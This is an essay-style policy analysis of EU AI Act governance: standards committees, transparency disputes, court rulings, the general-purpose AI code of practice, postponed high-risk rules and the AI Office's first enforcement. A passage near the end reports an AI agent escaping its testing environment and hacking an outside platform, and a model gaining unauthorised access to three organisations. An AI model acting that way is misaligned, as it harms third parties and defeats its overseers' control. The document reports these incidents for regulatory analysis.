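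Civil society does have some influence, however. The organisation for small businesses runs the working group drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the group on inclusiveness. Their influence is limited mostly by money and time. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, of which AI is only part. Its representative, Natalia Giorgi, said that taking part in the meetings and combining everyone's feedback was a full-time job. Dornier agreed that participation in AI standards was wider than usual, but wanted to see the votes before deciding whether it had made a difference.

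On balance, the evidence supports the claim that representation is poor, but it is clearer for the national committees that vote on standards than for the working groups that write them.

### What outsiders may know

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests.

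The Commission replied in February 2026 that it did not know the experts' affiliations, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's identity or employer, and their rules confine working documents to the organisations involved. The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude the companies that make AI systems, which have much of the expertise.

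That is a fair objection to banning people with conflicts of interest, but not to disclosing the conflicts. A Microsoft engineer could still contribute if the committee published the engineer's employer. The Commission's other reason was that disclosure might affect CEN-CENELEC's business model, which it said would have to be assessed first.

JTC 21 is more open than most standards committees. It has a public website, and in autumn 2024 Hallensleben published a "dashboard" of its projects, which he called "highly unusual". When a draft is ready, a public enquiry begins. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone with a stake from a CEN-CENELEC member country can then comment, without belonging to a national standards body. By then, however, the committee has made its main choices, and someone who objects to a five-point error gap may never learn who proposed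 it.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the summary of her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She was satisfied that the Commission held the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's role. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how. Her finding weakens the claim that nobody supervises the process, but it does not establish that JTC 21 is representative, because she was judging the Commission's conduct and has no authority over private standards bodies.

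### Accountability through the courts

Marsden had long wanted people to be able to challenge co-regulation in court, and had worried that private bodies might escape review. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have reduced that danger for harmonised standards.

*James Elliott Construction* (2016) began with a youth centre in Dublin, where floors and ceilings cracked because the crushed stone under the building contained pyrite, which can make the stone swell. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for the stone. The Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so it could interpret this one. It relied partly on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. It also held that the standard's presumption did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the stone was fit for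 sale under Irish law. By similar reasoning, an employer probably could not defeat a discrimination claim just by showing that its hiring software met a standard.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety. CEN sells its standards, and the Commission refused the request. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people should have free access to the law. The ruling gives an applicant who suspects unfair treatment a better chance of finding out how large an error gap the standard permits.

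It is less clear whether the public may see how the committee chose that gap. The Commission argued to the Ombudsman that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. On this view, drafts and minutes are not law, and the Commission has to withhold them to protect CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, so the Commission's reading is plausible but untested.

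The European Parliament or a member state can also challenge a standard politically, by formally objecting that it fails to meet the law's requirements. The Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect. Trade unions and consumer groups cannot start this procedure themselves, so they would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do it.

### Audit without enforcement

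In a talk in September 2024, Marsden complained of "cultures of audit not enforcement". Auditors check whether a company or a document meets a list of criteria. A system can have plenty of them but few enforcers, who investigate harm and can punish whoever caused it.

The EU's usual way of checking harmonised standards gives some support to this complaint. CEN-CENELEC's *restart of the HAS assessment system* (2022), a set of webinar slides, records that the Commission hired the accountancy and consulting firm Ernst & Young in August 2022, with a budget of €10.8 million, to manage the consultants who assess draft standards. New assessment reports would no longer name the consultant who wrote them. Ernst & Young also has several representatives on JTC 21, as does its rival Deloitte. If Ernst & Young had assessed the AI standards, it would have been checking work its own staff took part in.

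The Commission avoided this conflict by assessing the AI standards itself, with staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements.

They used the consultants' checklist, however, and it fits the hiring example awkwardly. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have tests that others can reproduce, and set requirements for the product rather than for the company. These criteria favour a definite limit on the error gap. But under the checklist, drafters should also avoid interpreting the law, and such a limit comes close to a ruling on how much discrimination the law allows. A committee may well be unable to follow both instructions.

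Marsden's complaint is consistent with the audits he had recommended since 2004. His co-regulatory audit would have examined the self-regulatory body itself, whereas the Commission's review mainly inspects the text that the body produces.

### Reform the committees or take the decision away

Cantero Gamito and Marsden wanted to reform standard-setting rather than abandon it. They called for continuous involvement of stakeholders, training, certification and surveillance, open methods for identifying risks, and risk assessment adapted to national contexts.

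Some of these remedies are easier to reconcile with the present system than others. Surveillance of products on sale could catch a biased hiring tool that had passed every procedural check. Open methods would require CEN and CENELEC to relax their confidentiality rules. National adaptation makes sense because the groups that face discrimination in hiring differ from country to country, but it is the hardest remedy to reconcile. The purpose of a harmonised standard is to let a company sell one product throughout the EU, and a company that had to pass a different test in each country would lose much of that benefit.

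Hallensleben has offered the best defence of the committees. In slides for a talk in Norway, Hallensleben (2025) wrote that standard-setters need to respect the outcome of political processes. He also listed the people the work requires, including specialists in AI, standardisation and fields such as health. He emphasised people who can write and, even more, people who can build consensus. On this account, politicians make the value judgements and a broad group of experts works out how to apply them. Consensus can also protect weaker participants, because an organisation without a vote can hold up a working group's draft by refusing to agree, whereas a majority could outvote it.

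The defence works when the law has settled the question. But on the error gap, politicians wrote only that the risk must be acceptable, so the committee has no political outcome to respect. Consensus also favours people who can attend every meeting, and Hallensleben himself told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when the non-profits "mobilise everything they can".

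Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs the consultancy Beyond Reach, would go further than Cantero Gamito and Marsden. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their "twin track" proposal. The standards bodies would go on writing standards meant mainly to make products work together or provide minimum levels of health and safety. Where a provider's interests conflict with those of other people, or where protecting those people is politically contentious, the Commission would preside over the drafting and issue the result as common specifications. Galvagna had also suggested common specifications, along with an institute to develop benchmarks.

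The hiring tool would clearly belong on the Commission's track, so Yeung and Shaw would take the decision about the error gap away from the private committee. Cantero Gamito and Marsden would leave the decision with the committee but change who takes part and how it works. In the terms of Marsden's earlier work, he and Cantero Gamito propose better co-regulation, while Yeung and Shaw's proposal is closer to statutory regulation.

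An advantage of Yeung and Shaw's plan is that the Commission answers to the European Parliament and must follow the EU's law on public access to documents. But the value judgement would be no easier for the Commission to make, and companies can lobby officials as well as committees. Someone would also have to decide which standards belong on which track, and Yeung and Shaw said the criteria needed more work. For now the Commission prefers the committees. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications for the Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

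## The AI Act's codes and standards in practice, 2025 and 2026

The EU has so far not used the standards committees for the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots. Providers of these models can instead follow a code of practice, which independent experts wrote at the invitation of the European AI Office. Companies were signing the code more than a year before JTC 21 finished its first standard for the Act.

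### From "mandatory self-regulation" to a voluntary code

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for the companies that develop these models. The dispute peaked in autumn 2023, during closed negotiations between the Parliament, the member states and the Commission over the law's final text. That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for the models themselves. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, under which developers would publish information about each model and face no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a domestic developer to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively.

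In Marsden's terms the phrase is close to a contradiction, since a code that the law makes compulsory is no longer self-regulation. The negotiators agreed on almost the reverse, an Act with binding duties and a voluntary code that gives providers one way to show they meet them. In 2022 Marsden had expected much the same combination of code and statute.

Leading AI scientists and researchers coordinated the drafting of the general-purpose AI code, which took nearly a year, according to Chatham House (2025). Goodwin's *European Commission Issues Comprehensive Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports almost 1,000 participants. The third draft slipped by at least a month while the working group chairs dealt with comments, some from hostile industry executives. The Act had called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July.

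The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter covers the material that developers use for training. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. Signatories to this chapter must assess whether their models could, for example, escape human control or help someone make biological weapons.

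They must also decide how much of such risk is acceptable, and justify their decision to the AI Office. Cantero Gamito and Marsden had objected to technical committees making this kind of judgement about high-risk systems. Companies make it under the code, though a public authority can question the result.

### What a signature is worth

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate. Signatories can therefore rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard for these models exists. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article from early 2025 on the policy choices hidden in the code, predicted that such a finding would give signatories a presumption of conformity. But *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026, says that only harmonised standards give this presumption,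 and the wording of the Act supports this reading.

Signing the code can still reduce a provider's fine, because the Commission must take commitments made under the code into account when it sets fines. The Commission may also give the code "general validity", a term the Act does not define. This might make the code binding on every provider, much as the German state can extend a wage agreement to a whole industry, or it might only confirm that the code is valid throughout the EU.

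Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. As of January 2026, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

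A company that refuses to sign the code has the same legal duties and must show in its own way that it meets them. Two lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry doubted that this left companies much choice. According to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, they pointed out that the AI Office would treat signatories who fell short as acting in good faith, and would support rather than penalise them. That grace period ended in August 2026.

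The AI Office's first formal letters to providers lend some support to the lawyers' view. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected a provider to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, the code has become the benchmark even for Meta, without any formal decision on general validity. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he has seen the process first-hand but is not neutral.

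### The code beside a harmonised standard

| | Code of practice | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Independent experts whom the AI Office appointed, after wide consultation | Experts in JTC 21, with national standards bodies voting on the drafts |
| Who approves it | The Commission and the AI Board assess whether it is adequate | The Commission assesses it and cites it in the Official Journal |
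| What following it earns | A recognised way to show compliance, and some credit if the Commission sets a fine | A presumption of conformity, so an authority has to prove a breach |
| Who enforces the duties behind it | The AI Office | National authorities, for most high-risk systems |

The code gave public officials more control over who wrote the text, but it offers companies less legal protection. It also meets one of Marsden's oldest conditions better than JTC 21 does, because the companies it covers did not write it, although they lobbied hard over the drafts.

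On Marsden's scale of state involvement, the code fits best at step 9, approved compulsory co-regulation, where harmonised standards also belong. This placement again applies his criteria and is not his own. Legal duties and fines back the code, and Cave and Marsden treated the force of legislation as the mark of co-regulation. There is also a case for step 8, approved self-regulation, since companies may decline to sign and nobody outside the Commission audits the process. General validity, on the broad reading, would remove most of the doubt.

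The scale also fits the code awkwardly because Marsden designed it for bodies that an industry sets up to regulate its own members, such as an association of internet providers, and the code has no such body. The Commission picked the drafters, approved their text and now punishes breaches of the law behind it, a larger role than governments usually have at step 9.

The Commission has since used the same method for the Act's rules on marking AI-generated content and deepfakes. It published a second draft of the code in March 2026 and expected to finish it by June, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Marsden's forecast that codes would become the preferred way to enforce technology law seems accurate so far.

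### Two missed deadlines and a postponed law

The standards for high-risk systems have gone much worse. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and then the extended one of August 2025, which the Commission had set in June. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, and companies would have had to obey them without the standards meant to explain them.

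In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for uses such as hiring, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) explains that, under the original proposal, the rules would start six months after the Commission decided that adequate standards or other support were available, or on set final dates if that decision never came. Until those dates, a private committee's progress on the standards would have helped determine when the rules took effect.

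The adopted law has fixed dates instead. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, announced its vote for the amendments on 16 June 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the rules for the uses the Act lists, including hiring, apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

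By late October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one standard for the Act, on providers' quality management systems. The rest were still in development, including those on risk management, data and human oversight. A standard must be cited in the Official Journal to have legal effect, and the European Parliament's briefing does not mention a citation for the finished one. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, and pointed their providers to the code.

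The company selling CV-screening software can therefore use the new standard to organise its compliance work, but it still has no European standard on how to test for bias. It may not get a clear answer from the later standards either. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, a 2026 paper on the Act's accuracy requirement, observes that European standard-setters typically avoid hard normative questions. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without defining it, so the provider may have to decide alone what level is appropriate.

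The postponement also strengthens Marsden's claim about deregulation, at least for a while. If the Act already prevents member states from passing stricter rules on the sale of hiring software, then until December 2027 it blocks those rules while its own do not yet apply. Lawyers could dispute how far the Act blocks national rules during a delay, and data protection and discrimination law fill part of the gap. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and criticises the same amendments as "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time.

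### Careful consensus or dependence?

The committee can reasonably defend its delay. It received its request more than a year before the EU published the final Act, so it began work while the requirements were still changing. It also had to write product standards about fundamental rights, with few precedents. Some of the delay probably improved the result. JTC 21 could have finished its quality management standard sooner by adopting the international one, but that standard's definition of "risk" was unsuitable.

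Consensus also gives standards much of their authority. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, argued that it has been central to their acceptance around the world when criticising reports that Europe wanted to bypass consensus to get its AI standards sooner. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional shortcuts. A small group of experts would complete the most delayed drafts, and a draft that won the vote at the public enquiry stage could be published without the usual second vote. The defence is weaker as a result, because the standards bodies gave up some of their normal procedure and most of the standards were still unfinished a year later.

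The EU institutions' response to the late standards is evidence that they depend on the standards bodies. After CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines, the Parliament and the Council changed the law to accommodate the delay. The Commission could have prepared its own common specifications, but preferred to give the committees more time.

Hennessy (2026), in a study of the EU's relations with standard-setters, finds that the EU has intervened in AI standards in exceptional ways. The EU admits that its officials took an active part in working group discussions, especially on difficult questions of fundamental rights. This goes further than the role of observer and adviser that the Commission describes, and private experts therefore did not settle those questions entirely among themselves.

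On balance, the delay is good evidence that the AI Act depends on a private committee, since the law had to wait for its standards, but poor evidence that the committee was careless or obstructive. The code of practice was about ten weeks late, while the first standard came some eighteen months after the original deadline. The code's chairs could settle the text without a vote of national bodies. They also had an easier task, because they could leave the acceptable level of risk to each company and the code carries less legal weight. The comparison suggests that the EU had a faster way to write rules, but not that it could have produced the same standards that way.

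### The AI Office starts asking questions

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers have had duties for new models since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by August 2025.

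The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Commission confirmed a week later that more than 30 providers had received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the Office or had not published summaries of their training data.

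Two incidents that summer presented a harder case. Both involved AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

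Both companies had signed the code, so the episode supports what Marsden and Meyer wrote about platforms in 2019, that self-reporting is weak without an independent check. It also shows the advantage of backing a code with a statute, since the regulator could stop relying on goodwill and demand answers.

Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in such cases, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers a model that escapes from a test. If it does not, the Commission would lack its strongest powers in a situation where a provider has lost control of a model.

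Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, was more confident. In September he called the Act "fully enforced" and said the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully enforced" was too strong, because the high-risk rules would not apply for another fifteen months.

In a statement issued by Monash University (2023), Marsden saw "very little prospect" of the Act regulating the industry's worst excesses. His main criticisms of the Act date from 2023 and 2024, so any verdict on these later events applies his criteria but is not his own. For general-purpose models, he now looks too pessimistic about whether anyone would try to enforce the Act, since the AI Office used its powers within a month. But the reported actions are requests for information rather than fines or recalls. They are closer to the "audit" he complained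 of in 2024 than to the enforcement he wanted, though an investigator has to start by asking for documents.

His doubts about national enforcement remain largely untested, because most of the high-risk rules that national authorities will enforce do not yet apply. But the early signs are not encouraging. According to the European Parliament's briefing, difficulty in setting up national governance was another reason for the 2026 amendments.

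### The Commission in several roles

One of Marsden's criteria is that different bodies should hold a scheme's powers, but the Commission appointed the code's drafters, judged the result and now enforces the law behind it. His criticisms of the standards committees did not cover this problem. Under the GDPR, which also provides for codes of conduct, independent data protection authorities enforce the law.

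The Commission also wants Europe to have a successful AI industry, and it proposed the 2026 amendments partly to reduce the burden on companies. So it may be tempted to go easy on a European developer, or on all developers when competitiveness is the political priority. The letters to more than 30 providers are some evidence against this, but a costly decision against a company such as Mistral would be stronger evidence.

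Companies can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. People harmed by a model have fewer legal options. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers, but the Act's specific right to complain to the Office belongs to companies that build products on the models. Marsden and Meyer wanted independent appeal for users of online platforms, but the code provides no comparable appeal for users of AI models.
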